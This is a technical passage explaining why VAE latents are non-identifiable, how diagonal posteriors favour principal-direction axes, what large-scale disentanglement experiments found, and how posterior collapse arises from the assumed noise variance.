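The one real difference between the Gaussian and Laplace cases is how hard it is for the decoder to undo the transformation. The decoder's first layer can absorb a rotation of a Gaussian prior without extra computation, but with a Laplace prior the decoder must first compute the inverse of a nonlinear function. A flexible network can approximate this inverse and a linear decoder cannot, so the theorem does not apply to linear ICA. Later sections discuss how much the decoder must be restricted for a sparse prior to fix the axes.

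### The older result from nonlinear ICA

None of this surprised specialists. In an appendix, Khemakhem and colleagues present the three-step construction as one of two well-known proofs. They adapt the other from Hyvärinen and Pajunen's 1999 paper on the existence and uniqueness of solutions to nonlinear ICA, the problem of recovering independent sources from an unknown nonlinear mixture of them. According to the 1999 theorem, for any random vector, there is a transformation that turns it into independent standard normal variables, the first of which is just a monotonic rescaling of the vector's first entry.

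The proof handles one variable at a time, much as Gram–Schmidt orthogonalisation does for vectors. If two pixels $x_1$ and $x_2$ are standard normal with correlation 0.8, we can keep $x_1$ and replace $x_2$ with $(x_2 - 0.8x_1)/0.6$, which is standard normal and independent of $x_1$. For non-Gaussian pixels, the conditional cumulative distribution function of $x_2$ given $x_1$ replaces this formula. Keeping $x_2$ and adjusting $x_1$ works equally well. Either way, the two resulting variables are independent and generate the data perfectly, so a search for independent sources could return either pixel as one of them. Khemakhem and colleagues rightly call this conclusion "absurd", since nobody thinks that the top-left pixel of a photograph is one of its causes. Independence is too weak a requirement to identify the true sources when the mixing function can be anything.

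The older theorem also covers priors with dependent latents, which the 2019 theorem does not. The proof transforms the latents into independent Gaussians, rotates them, and inverts the transformation. Learning a more complicated prior therefore does not make the latents identifiable either.

The 2019 theorem added less than its reputation suggests. Locatello's doctoral thesis, *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning* (2021), lists how it differs from the 1999 construction. In the 2019 theorem, the data can be noisy and can have a different number of dimensions from the code, and the alternative latents are completely entangled with the original ones. The 1999 construction leaves one variable essentially unchanged, so it shows that solutions are not unique, but not that they can differ in every latent.

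### Does structure in real data rescue disentanglement?

One reply is that a method does not need to work on every possible data set. Photographs of faces come from a particular physical process, and a nonlinear mixture of smile and head angle may be a far less natural description of that process than the two separate variables. If learning methods are biased towards natural descriptions, they could find the right one even though the likelihood does not determine it.

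Locatello and colleagues agree with much of this. They write that the theorem ignores whatever structure real generating processes have, and that disentanglement may still be possible in practice. They say it requires inductive biases, meaning anything that makes a method prefer some solutions to others that fit equally well. In their view, the method must prefer a specific set of solutions, and the data must be such that those solutions match the true factors. For example, a method that favours latents that each affect a small patch of the image would do well if the true factors were the colours of separate objects, and badly if they were the brightness and hue of the whole scene.

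Read literally, "impossible without inductive biases" does not rule out success for any trained model, because every trained VAE has an architecture, an optimiser and a starting point, and each of these favours some solutions. In practice, the theorem shifts the burden of proof to anyone who labels a latent "smile". They have to name the bias that picked this axis and give a reason to think that bias suits faces.

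### The experiment with 12,000 models

Locatello recalls in his thesis that, after proving the theorem, the team wanted to find the bias that made existing methods work and build a better method from it. They trained six VAE variants on seven data sets, each at six regularisation strengths (the weight of the added penalty) and with 50 random seeds, for a total of 12,600 models. All of them used the same convolutional architecture and ten latents. The data sets were images of simple shapes, cars, toys and coloured 3D scenes whose true factors are known, including three versions of the shapes with random colours, noise or patches of a painting in the background. The team then scored every model on six measures of disentanglement.

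No variant consistently outperformed the others. The training method alone explained 37% of the variance in models' scores on average, and adding the regularisation strength raised this to 59%. The researchers attribute the remaining 41% to the random seed, which affects only chance events such as the initial weights. A lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one.

Without labels, the team found no way to recognise which runs had disentangled well. They tried the reconstruction error, the KL term, the ELBO and the dependence between latents, but none tracked disentanglement reliably across data sets. They also tried choosing the method and regularisation strength on a labelled data set and reusing them elsewhere, though even with the best settings, results would still depend on the random seed. On the same data set and measure, with a new seed, the chosen setting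 did at least as well as a randomly selected model in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on a different data set and to 54.9%, barely better than chance, when the measure also differed.

The results are what one would expect if many sets of axes score almost equally well on the training objective, but they do not test the theorem. The random seed would also matter if the objective had a clear optimum that training often missed. The true factors in these data sets are discrete and uniformly distributed, whereas the models assumed Gaussian latents, so the generating process lay outside the model class. The team fixed the range of regularisation strengths in advance, and they acknowledge that some variants might have done better with other values. They varied neither the architecture nor the number of latents. The experiment does show that, in practice, a researcher using these methods without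 labels could not tell a disentangled model from an entangled one, even on synthetic images that are easier than most real applications.

*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) expands the study to more than 14,000 models, eight data sets and seven measures, and reaches the same conclusions. It also reports that the measures differ systematically in which models they rate as disentangled. A high score on one measure is therefore weaker evidence of disentanglement than it appears.

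In both versions, the team also tested whether a classifier needs fewer labelled examples when trained on disentangled codes, as it should if such codes make later learning easier. They did not find that higher disentanglement scores reliably improved the ratio of accuracy with 100 examples to accuracy with 10,000. They advise caution about this result because few of their models were well disentangled.

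### Using more than the data alone

The theorem concerns learners that use only $x$, so any further information about the factors can help choose between models that fit $x$ equally well. Locatello reports in his thesis that labels for between 0.01% and 0.5% of the images were enough to train and select disentangled models on seven data sets, even when the labels were imprecise. He also describes a weakly supervised setting in which the model is identifiable even though nobody observes the factors' values. Labels are of limited use for reading latents, because one must already know which factors to label.

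Khemakhem and colleagues take a different route with the identifiable VAE, or iVAE. For every data point the model also observes an auxiliary variable $u$, such as a class label or the time at which someone recorded the data. The latents are independent given $u$, but their distributions change with it:

$$p(z \mid u) = \prod_{i=1}^{m} \frac{Q_i(z_i)}{Z_i(u)} \exp\!\Big(\sum_{j=1}^{k} T_{ij}(z_i)\,\lambda_{ij}(u)\Big).$$

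This is an exponential family, a broad class that includes the Gaussian. The functions $T_{ij}$ determine which aspects of latent $i$ can vary with $u$, and $\lambda_{ij}(u)$ determines how they vary. For a Gaussian whose mean and variance both depend on $u$, $k = 2$, with $T_{i1} = z_i$ and $T_{i2} = z_i^2$. The factor $Q_i$ does not depend on $u$, and $Z_i(u)$ makes the density integrate to one.

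For any single value of $u$, the three-step construction still works. But the cumulative distributions differ from one value of $u$ to the next, so the map $f$ generally does too, and the decoder, which does not see $u$, can undo only one such map. Suppose a recording has two segments. In the first, both latents have variance 1. In the second, the first latent has variance 4 and the other still has variance 1. A 45-degree rotation preserves the distribution in the first segment, but in the second it changes the covariance to

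$$R\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}R^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The rotated latents now have a correlation of 0.6, which violates the requirement of independence given $u$. In this example, two segments rule out every linear mixing of the latents. Ruling out nonlinear mixing takes more segments. The theorem behind iVAE requires $mk + 1$ values of $u$ whose parameters $\lambda(u)$ differ in linearly independent ways, which means 11 values for five latents with changing means and variances. It also requires a one-to-one decoder and additive noise. Under some further smoothness conditions, the latents are then identifiable up to their order and a separate, possibly nonlinear, rescaling of each. This is close to the signed permutation needed to interpret latents individually.

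An auxiliary variable $u$ does not always remove the rotation. Khemakhem and colleagues prove that the rotation remains if the latents are Gaussian and only their means change with $u$. Every segment then has the same spherical cloud of codes, centred in a different place. Rotating the latents moves the centres but leaves the clouds spherical, and the model learns the rotated centres. A class label that shifts each latent's mean without changing its spread therefore does not help choose the axes.

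In the iVAE simulations, which used 40 segments of 1,000 points each, iVAE's lead over ordinary VAEs grew as the number of latents rose from two to five. The ordinary models did not receive the segment labels, so this lead reflects the value of the extra information more than a better way of learning from $x$. The guarantee for training, unlike the one for the likelihood, also assumes an encoder flexible enough to represent the true posterior, but the simulations used a diagonal one. The published paper claimed that the result extends to discrete data, but the team later withdrew this claim after finding an error in the proof. Their experiments suggest that the claim may still hold, but the theorem does not currently cover VAEs that model images as binary pixels.

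## Why do trained models settle on particular axes anyway?

An ordinary VAE receives no labels and no auxiliary variable, so its likelihood is the same for every rotation of the latents. Yet trained VAEs often end up with axes that people can interpret, and on some data repeated runs produce the same ones. The main reason is the diagonal posterior. Most rotations create correlations between the latents within each posterior, which a diagonal encoder cannot represent, so the ELBO drops. The resulting axes are principal directions of the data, which match the true features only in favourable cases.

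### What a rotation costs

In the linear example with $A = \mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$ and noise variance 1, the posterior covariance is $\mathrm{diag}(0.2, 0.5)$. A diagonal encoder matches this exactly, so the ELBO equals the log-likelihood. After a 45-degree rotation, both posterior variances are 0.35 and the covariance between the latents is −0.15. The encoder can still output the right mean, but it has to approximate the covariance with a diagonal matrix.

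The ELBO then falls below the log-likelihood by the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution and the true posterior. If $P$ is the inverse of the posterior covariance, the best diagonal approximation has variances $1/P_{jj}$, and the remaining gap is

$$\text{gap} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\sum_j \log P_{jj} - \log\det P\Big).$$

With noise variance 1, $P$ is the matrix $M_R$ from the earlier example, which has 3.5 in both diagonal positions and a determinant of 10. The gap is $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(3.5^2/10)$, or about 0.10 nats. It is the same for every input because the posterior covariance in a linear model does not depend on $x$. The encoder's best variances are $1/3.5 \approx 0.29$, somewhat smaller than the true 0.35.

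For a rotation by any angle $\varphi$, the gap in this example is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log\!\left(1 + 0.225\,\sin^2 2\varphi\right).$$

The average log-likelihood is −3.99 nats at every angle, so only the gap between it and the ELBO varies with rotation. This gap is zero at 0 degrees and again at 90, where the latents swap places and one changes sign. Maximising the ELBO therefore selects $R = I$, up to order and sign, which is the choice that Tipping and Bishop made by convention. A 10-degree error lowers the ELBO by only 0.013 nats, so correcting the last few degrees improves the objective very little.

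In the equal-strength case from earlier, the gap is zero at every angle.

### When the axes stay free

Independent latents stay independent under every rotation only if their variances are equal and, as Kumar and Poole add, the posterior is Gaussian. If either condition fails, some rotations lower the ELBO. The Gaussian condition comes from the Darmois–Skitovich theorem, which implies that independent non-Gaussian variables become dependent when a rotation mixes them. Researchers also use this theorem to prove that linear ICA is identifiable. Neither condition requires a linear decoder.

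The training objective can fix some axes but not others. If the posterior variances are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.5, rotating the first two latents into each other leaves the objective unchanged, while the third stays fixed. With a nonlinear decoder, the variances differ from input to input, and a rotation leaves the objective unchanged only if the latents it mixes have equal variances at every input. Exact equality is therefore unlikely in a nonlinear model, though near-equality may be common.

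These conditions assume that the encoder can match the true posterior. Kumar and Poole also prove a result for encoders that cannot. It assumes that every rotation that mixes latents turns every distribution the encoder can produce into one it cannot. It also assumes that if these rotated distributions are added to the encoder's family, the best approximation to the true posterior in the enlarged family is unique. Under these assumptions, rotating the optimal model strictly lowers the β-VAE objective. Diagonal Gaussians do not quite satisfy the first assumption, because some have equal variances. Kumar and Poole nonetheless expect standard VAEs to have no rotational ambiguity unless variances coincide.

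Kumar and Poole tested the effect of a diagonal posterior covariance on two-dimensional data, with 420 training runs for each type of decoder. They stopped the runs at different points and compared each run's ELBO with the angle between the true latents and the inferred means. With a diagonal covariance, the runs approached a single solution as the ELBO rose, up to the order and sign of the latents. Gradient descent on the ordinary parameters also biased the runs toward particular axes, so they wrote the encoder's parameters in randomly rotated coordinates, with a new rotation for each run. In ordinary training, the optimiser may therefore add to the effect of the diagonal posterior.

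Rolínek and colleagues repeated their experiment on two equally strong features, this time stretching one feature by 20% or 50%. The last column of the table gives the gap formula's value for this setting in the limit of zero noise, which is a good approximation for the very small β they used.

| Ratio of feature strengths | Disentanglement score (mean ± standard deviation) | Cost of the worst rotation, in nats |
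|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.51 ± 0.28 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.76 ± 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | 0.98 ± 0.06 | 0.08 |

A 20% difference in strength improves the average score, but the runs still vary almost as much as with equal strengths. The preference for particular axes is apparently too weak at that level for training to reach them reliably. With a 50% difference, nearly every run recovers the axes.

### Why the decoder's columns become perpendicular

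Rolínek and colleagues' argument covers nonlinear decoders and uses the decoder's Jacobian $J$, the matrix of partial derivatives at a given code. Column $c_j$ is the direction in which the output moves when latent $j$ changes slightly.

The encoder adds independent noise with variance $\sigma_j^2$ to each latent. For small noise, the expected squared error that this adds to the reconstruction is

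$$\mathbb{E}\,\|J\epsilon\|^2 = \sum_{j=1}^{m} \sigma_j^2\,\|c_j\|^2.$$

Reducing the noise in the latents improves reconstruction but increases the KL term. When the latents in use have small variances, the part of the KL term that depends on the variances is roughly $-\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j \log \sigma_j^2$, so fixing this part fixes the product of the variances. This leaves open how the noise is distributed among the latents.

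1. For a given decoder, the error is smallest when $\sigma_j^2\|c_j\|^2$ is the same for every latent. Latents that affect the output strongly receive less noise. This follows from the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means.
2. The smallest achievable error then depends only on the product of the column lengths, $\prod_j \|c_j\|$.
3. Rotating the latents changes the individual column lengths but preserves the volume of the box that the columns span. The product of the lengths is at least this volume, with equality exactly when the columns are perpendicular (Hadamard's inequality).

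The best rotation therefore makes the columns of $J$ perpendicular. In an example from the paper, the decoder has columns $(4, -3, 5)$ and $(1, 1, -1)$, with squared lengths 50 and 3. At a fixed budget, its smallest error is 24.5 units. After a 45-degree rotation, the squared lengths are 30.5 and 22.5, and the smallest error is 52.4. The original columns are not quite perpendicular, so rotating them by about 5 degrees instead would reduce the error to 23.2.

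The theorem is about a simplified problem. It holds the reconstruction from the posterior mean fixed, linearises the decoder around each code, and minimises the sum of the logarithms of the noise errors instead of the errors themselves. A corollary drops the logarithm for a single input. Kumar and Poole reach a similar conclusion by a different route. For Gaussian noise of unit variance, they derive the best encoder covariance as approximately

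$$\Sigma(x) = \left(I + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,J^\top J\right)^{-1}.$$

This is the linear model's posterior covariance with $J$ in place of $A$ and β in place of the noise variance. A diagonal $\Sigma$ therefore pushes $J^\top J$ towards a diagonal matrix, which means the columns of $J$ become closer to perpendicular. For binary pixels, this applies instead to the columns of a Jacobian reweighted pixel by pixel. Kumar and Poole also trained VAEs on handwritten digits, using encoders that allowed correlations only within blocks of two or three latents. In many cases $J^\top J$ had matching blocks, as expected from the formula.

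Rolínek and colleagues tested the role of the diagonal posterior by training a β-VAE with a full covariance matrix. They measured how far the columns of each decoder's Jacobian were from perpendicular, where zero means exactly perpendicular. The table gives this distance first, then the disentanglement score. dSprites is a standard set of computer-generated images of simple shapes. Both synthetic data sets have two features.

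| Data | β-VAE, diagonal | β-VAE, full covariance | Plain autoencoder | Random decoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.76 / 0.33 | 1.73 / 0.12 | 1.62 / 0.09 | 1.86 |
| Synthetic, linear | 0.00 / 0.99 | 0.34 / 0.71 | 0.33 / 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Synthetic, nonlinear | 0.18 / 0.73 | 0.55 / 0.42 | 0.54 / 0.59 | 0.89 |

The β-VAE with a full covariance did no better than a plain autoencoder on either measure. This is good evidence that the diagonal restriction causes the alignment, since the two β-VAEs otherwise share the same objective. It is weaker evidence that the alignment produces disentanglement on realistic data. On dSprites the columns were still far from perpendicular and the score was only 0.33. However, among restarts of the same β-VAE, the runs with more nearly perpendicular columns scored higher.

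### How this fits with the invariance theorem

These results are consistent with the theorem of Mathieu and colleagues that the β-VAE objective is invariant to rotation. The theorem rotates the encoder's covariance along with its mean, which a diagonal encoder usually cannot do. The full-covariance β-VAE in the table can, and its axes were no better aligned than a plain autoencoder's.

Mathieu and colleagues acknowledge that β can influence disentanglement indirectly when the encoder is diagonal, but in their dSprites experiments, raising β with an isotropic prior did not improve it. On the same images, Rolínek and colleagues, using a different disentanglement measure, report a score of 0.21 for an ordinary VAE and 0.33 for a β-VAE with β = 4. The gap between these scores is about as large as their standard deviations, 0.10 and 0.15. A larger β is therefore at best an unreliable way to strengthen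 the preference for particular axes. If β is too small, the pressure towards perpendicular columns is negligible, and if it is too large, the model stops using some of its latents.

The impossibility theorem of Locatello and colleagues compares models with the same likelihood. Mathieu and colleagues point out that such models can have different ELBOs, because the encoder's noise favours codes in which nearby points represent similar data. They name rotation under an isotropic Gaussian prior as an important exception, since it leaves the ELBO unchanged. With a diagonal encoder, this is true only when the rotated latents have equal variances. A VAE can therefore have a unique best solution despite the theorem, though the axes of that solution may still be wrong.

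### Principal directions instead of features

Suppose two independent features have equal strength, and their directions in a two-dimensional data space are 60 degrees apart, at 0 and 60 degrees. The loading matrix and the covariance it produces are

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0 & 0.87 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad AA^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1.25 & 0.43 \\ 0.43 & 0.75 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The covariance has eigenvalue 1.5 along the 30-degree direction, halfway between the features, and 0.5 along the 120-degree direction. A linear VAE with a diagonal encoder aligns its axes with these directions. Its latents are $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(f_2 - f_1)/\sqrt{2}$, so each mixes both features equally, and the MCC is 0.71.

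In this case, the ELBO is lower for the true features than for the blended latents. If the latents were the true features and the noise variance were 1, the inverse posterior covariance would have 2 on the diagonal and 0.5 off it, and the ELBO would be 0.03 nats per input below the log-likelihood. With the blended latents, the ELBO equals the log-likelihood. Both models have the same likelihood, so more data would only make it more certain that a VAE learns the blend.

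The result depends on both the angle between the features and their strengths. If the strengths are $a$ and $b$ and the angle is $\theta$, the preferred latents differ from the true ones by a rotation $\varphi$ with

$$\tan 2\varphi = \frac{2ab\cos\theta}{a^2 - b^2}.$$

As the noise goes to zero, the cost of using the true features as latents approaches $-\log\sin\theta$.

| Strengths | Angle between features | Rotation away from the true latents | Cost of the true latents, in nats |
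|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 90° | 0° | 0 |
| 5 and 1 | 60° | 6° | 0.14 |
| 2 and 1 | 60° | 17° | 0.14 |
| Equal | 60° | 45° | 0.14 |
| Equal | 89° | 45° | 0.0002 |
| Equal | 90° | No preference | 0 |

The fifth row shows that being roughly perpendicular is not enough when features are equally strong, because even a one-degree departure from a right angle moves the optimum all the way to an even blend. The penalty for the true latents is so small that it would barely affect training, so in practice the axes would be close to arbitrary. The problem is much smaller when features differ greatly in strength, because the strongest principal direction then lies close to the strongest feature.

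Zietlow, Rolínek and Martius (2021), in *Demystifying Inductive Biases for β-VAE Based Architectures*, confirm the connection to principal directions for linear VAEs by proving that, with the reconstructions held fixed, minimising the error from encoder noise aligns the latents with the principal components of the data. They note that perpendicular decoder columns alone do not guarantee this alignment, because a linear decoder could have perpendicular columns in other directions if the posterior means were correlated.

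A nonlinear VAE responds to the local structure of the data. The encoder's noise reaches only a small neighbourhood of each code, so the learned axes depend on the data's principal directions within that neighbourhood. Zietlow and colleagues illustrate this with data made up of many small clusters whose natural axes differ from those of the whole cloud. A linear VAE follows the axes of the whole cloud, while a nonlinear one follows those of the clusters.

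### Small changes to the data that destroy disentanglement

If nonlinear VAEs follow local variance, their success on standard benchmarks may depend on how the images vary locally. Zietlow and colleagues tested this by slightly altering the images without changing the true factors.

They first trained a β-VAE several times on the original images and picked the most and the least disentangled runs. They then trained a network to compute a small change to each image from its true factors. It learned changes that made the images easier to reconstruct from the entangled code and harder to reconstruct from the disentangled one. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, and no pixel changed by more than 0.1 on dSprites or 0.175 on Shapes3D, a set of coloured 3D scenes. As a control, they added random noise of the same maximum size.

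The table shows the mutual information gap, averaged over ten seeds. For each factor, the gap is the information that the most informative latent carries about it, minus the information that the second most informative latent carries. A perfect score is 1. Plain autoencoders scored 0.09 on the original dSprites images and 0.06 on Shapes3D.

| Method | dSprites: original | Altered | Noise | Shapes3D: original | Altered | Noise |
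|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.66 |
| FactorVAE | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| SlowVAE | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.60 |
| PCL | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

On Shapes3D, the β-VAE's score fell almost to that of a plain autoencoder, while random noise alone did not lower it. The dSprites result is less clear, because noise alone accounts for more than half of the β-VAE's drop and lowered FactorVAE's score more than the targeted change did. Scores on other disentanglement measures generally fell by less. On one, for example, the β-VAE's score went from 0.80 to 0.54 on Shapes3D.

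SlowVAE and permutation contrastive learning (PCL) both learn from sequences whose factors change over time, and both are supported by identifiability arguments. SlowVAE still lost most of its score on Shapes3D, while PCL, which has no encoder noise and no ELBO, was unaffected. Proving a model identifiable therefore did not ensure that its VAE implementation found the true factors, possibly because the diagonal posterior had a stronger effect than the information from time.

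Retuning generally did not restore the scores. Stronger regularisation recovered some of the loss, but only in models that were left using too few latents to represent all the factors.

The alterations were designed to defeat VAEs, so this experiment cannot show how often natural data would defeat them. Zietlow and colleagues leave open whether real data have the helpful local structure of the benchmarks. They show that high benchmark scores came largely from that structure, and that having the same factors in new images is not enough to produce high scores.

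In the runs on unaltered Shapes3D images, several of the entangled models mixed wall colour and camera orientation in much the same way, with colour as an angle in the plane of two latents and orientation as the distance from the centre. This suggests that the objective has a few distinct local optima, some disentangled and some not, and that the starting point determines which one a run reaches. The large effect of random seeds in the 12,600-model experiment is consistent with this. Kumar and Poole offer other possible explanations for that effect, including incomplete training, too little data, and disentanglement measures that react to harmless rescalings of single latents.

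### The case for welcoming the bias

Reizinger, Gresele and colleagues (2022), in *Embrace the Gap*, take a more favourable view. They study VAEs in which the decoder's noise is close to zero, and prove that the best encoder then approximately inverts the decoder. With this encoder, the ELBO becomes

$$\text{ELBO}(x) \approx \log p(x) - \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{m} \log\|c_j\| - \log|\det J|\Big).$$

The term in brackets is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the decoder's columns are perpendicular. In the linear examples, it equals the amount by which a rotation lowers the ELBO when noise is low. It is 0.22 nats for $A = \mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$ turned by 45 degrees, and 0.14 nats for the true latents of the 60-degree example. The gap between the ELBO and the likelihood therefore acts like an explicit penalty on decoder columns that aren't perpendicular.

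Gresele and others had earlier proposed the same penalty under the name of independent mechanism analysis. They assumed that the true factors of a process influence the data through separate mechanisms, and that the columns of the true decoder are therefore perpendicular. If that holds, a VAE's bias pushes it towards the true factors. Reizinger and colleagues report that, on synthetic and image data, VAEs recovered the true factors when the data satisfied this condition.

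The proof needs strong assumptions. The decoder must be smooth and invertible, with as many outputs as latents, but an image has far more pixels than a VAE has latents. The encoder must be able to approximate any mean and variance function. The prior must be smooth and log-concave. A Gaussian prior meets both conditions, but a Laplace prior is not smooth at its peak.

Perpendicular columns do not fully determine the latents either. The condition rules out the standard counterexamples from nonlinear ICA, but Reizinger and colleagues state that nobody has proved full identifiability for this class of decoders. Under an isotropic Gaussian prior, some ambiguity certainly remains in the equal-variance case, where the columns are also equally long, because every rotation keeps them perpendicular and equal in length.

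The favourable reading and the experiments of Zietlow and colleagues agree on what a VAE does, but differ in how much they assume about the data. We cannot tell from the fit whether the true columns are perpendicular, because a model with perpendicular columns exists for the 60-degree data too. In photographs, features that affect separate pixels automatically have perpendicular columns. A smile and a turn of the head both change the pixels around the mouth, so their columns are perpendicular only if those shared changes cancel out.

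Requiring each latent to affect separate pixels would support a stronger guarantee, but a diagonal posterior does not impose that requirement. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, treat perpendicular columns as one of several ways to define factors by how they act on the data. One of their theorems shows that if each true factor affects its own set of observed coordinates, and the learned decoder is constrained to have the same kind of separation, the factors are identifiable, at least locally, even if they are statistically dependent. For two features of strength 2 that each affect one pixel, the columns are $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$. A 45-degree rotation turns them into $(1.41, -1.41)$ and $(1.41, 1.41)$, which are still perpendicular, but each latent now changes both pixels. The rotated model has the same ELBO, so an ordinary VAE does not favor the original over it,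 but a separate-pixel requirement would rule it out.

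## What is posterior collapse, and how does it relate to rotation?

A latent has collapsed when its posterior equals its prior for every input, so it carries no information about the input. Under rotational non-identifiability, a latent's axis is arbitrary, but the latent still carries information. Researchers describe both problems as non-identifiability, but they have different causes, and fixing one does not fix the other.

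### Signs of collapse

In trained networks, the posterior of a collapsed latent only approaches a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on every input, so counting collapsed latents requires a cutoff. In *Don't Blame the ELBO! A Linear VAE Perspective on Posterior Collapse*, Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) call a latent $(\epsilon, \delta)$-collapsed if its divergence is below $\epsilon$ on at least a fraction $1 - \delta$ of inputs. Their tables use 0.01 for both. Another common measure is the number of "active units", the latents whose posterior mean has a variance above 0.01 across the data set.

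These measures can disagree near the cutoff. In a linear model, a latent whose posterior mean has variance 0.005 is not an active unit. But its divergence exceeds 0.01 nats on about 5% of inputs, so it has not collapsed by the other definition.

A third measure is the mutual information $I(x; z)$ between inputs and codes. The average divergence splits into this information and a mismatch between the overall distribution of codes, $q(z)$, and the prior:

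$$\mathbb{E}_x\, D_{KL}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) = I(x; z) + D_{KL}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big).$$

A divergence near zero therefore means that the latent variable carries almost no information about the input, but a positive divergence does not guarantee that it carries any. An encoder that outputs a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1 for every input has a divergence of 0.125 nats, even though the latent variable is independent of the input.

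### The threshold in a linear model

In the linear Gaussian model, collapse follows from a short calculation. Take one principal direction of the data, with variance $v$, and let a single latent act along it with strength $a$. The model then gives this direction a variance of $a^2 + s^2$, where $s^2$ is the decoder's noise variance. Up to a constant, the average log-likelihood along the direction and its slope are

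$$\ell(a) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log(a^2 + s^2) + \frac{v}{a^2 + s^2}\right], \qquad \ell'(a) = \frac{a\,(v - a^2 - s^2)}{(a^2 + s^2)^2}.$$

If the data variance $v$ along a direction exceeds the noise variance $s^2$, the slope pushes $a$ away from zero until $a^2 = v - s^2$. If $v \le s^2$, the slope always points back towards zero, so the best decoder ignores the latent.

For a direction that does not collapse, the posterior variance is $s^2/v$ and the posterior mean has variance $1 - s^2/v$ across the data. Substituting these into the KL formula gives an average divergence of $\tfrac{1}{2}\log(v/s^2)$. The table uses a fixed noise variance of 0.5. Its last two columns show how much the latent improves the reconstruction term and how much of that improvement is left after subtracting the divergence.

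| Data variance | Posterior variance | Variance of the posterior mean | Divergence (nats) | Reconstruction gain (nats) | Net gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.125 | 0.875 | 1.04 | 3.50 | 2.46 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a linear VAE, collapse comes entirely from assuming too much noise. Collapse is usually attributed to the KL term, which pulls posteriors towards the prior, but the calculation above maximises the likelihood directly and has no KL term. Lucas and colleagues also prove that the ELBO of a linear VAE has no local maxima beyond those of the likelihood.

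Weighting the divergence by β has the same effect as multiplying the noise variance by β, apart from an overall scale. With β = 4, the threshold in the example rises from 0.5 to 2, so the model keeps only the first direction.

A collapsed latent does not necessarily correspond to a lost feature. In the earlier example, two equally strong features have directions 60 degrees apart, and the data variances along the principal directions are 1.5 and 0.5. If the data contain no noise but the decoder assumes a noise variance of 1, the second direction collapses. The surviving latent follows $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$, and the code loses the difference between the features. Each feature is half lost, so the number of surviving latents is a poor guide to how many features the model found.

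### Learning the noise variance

Lucas and colleagues note that many public VAE implementations fix the noise variance at 1. If a linear VAE learns the noise variance instead, the learned value is the average variance of the directions the model leaves out. This average cannot exceed the variance of any direction the model keeps, so no leading direction collapses unless the variances tie. The collapsed solutions also stop being local maxima, because the model can escape them by reducing the noise.

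Nonlinear VAEs behave less predictably than linear ones. The table gives the percentage of latents that collapsed, averaged over five runs, when Lucas and colleagues trained networks with 200 latents on MNIST handwritten digits and networks with 500 latents on CelebA face photographs.

| Initial noise variance | MNIST, fixed | MNIST, learned | CelebA, fixed | CelebA, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
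| 10 | 90 | 74 | 81 | 53 |
| 1 | 27 | 48 | 3 | 55 |
| 0.1 | 3 | 29 | 33 | 29 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 23 | 0 | 6 |

Even when the noise variance was learned, collapse still depended on its initial value, which the linear theory does not predict. When the noise variance was fixed on CelebA, the share of collapsed latents did not fall steadily from one setting to the next. It was 75% at a noise variance of 0.3, a setting the table omits.

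Less collapse did not mean a better fit. Among the MNIST networks, the best ELBO, −1,005 nats, came from runs in which 58% of latents had collapsed. The learned-noise setting with the least collapse, 17%, reached −1,034 nats. Some latents collapse because they are not needed to fit the data.

A popular remedy is KL annealing, which raises the weight on the KL divergence from 0 to 1 early in training. With a fixed noise variance, annealing reduced collapse only until the weight reached 1. When the model also learned the noise variance, it converged to a smaller value and ended with less collapse, as expected if the noise were the underlying cause.

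### Collapse as a phase transition

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Posterior Collapse as a Phase Transition in Variational Autoencoders*, extend the threshold to nonlinear networks. A phase transition is an abrupt change in a system's behaviour as some quantity passes a critical value, as when water freezes. In the fully collapsed solution, the decoder always outputs the mean of the data. The researchers show that no small change to the encoder and decoder can improve this solution's ELBO if the noise variance exceeds the largest eigenvalue of the data's covariance matrix. For a β-VAE, the same holds if β times the noise variance exceeds that eigenvalue.

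Li and colleagues checked this on eight-dimensional Gaussian data whose largest variance was 1, using four latents. The total divergence fell to zero as the noise variance approached 1, had a kink there, and stayed at zero for larger values. The linear formula accounts for this curve. At a noise variance of 0.5, it predicts 1.09 nats, and the curve they fitted to their measurements gives 1.11. The formula also puts a separate kink at each principal variance, which agrees with their observation that latents seem to collapse one after another. On downsized greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs and on Fashion-MNIST images of clothing, collapse again set in near the predicted values, 23.78 and 22.15.

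Li and colleagues' criterion shows only that collapse is a local optimum, although they call it architecture-independent, and their proof treats the data as Gaussian. The criterion can fail on sparse data. Suppose $x$ is 0 on 99% of inputs and otherwise 10 or −10 with equal probability, so its variance is 1, and let the noise variance be 1.2. A VAE should collapse according to the criterion. But suppose the decoder outputs 10 for $z > 2.58$, −10 for $z < -2.58$ and 0 in between, and the encoder outputs means of ±4 with standard deviation 0.4 for the rare inputs, and mean 0 with standard deviation 0.75 for the rest. The average ELBO is then about 0.24 nats higher than under collapse, though training that starts near the collapsed solution might never find this better one.

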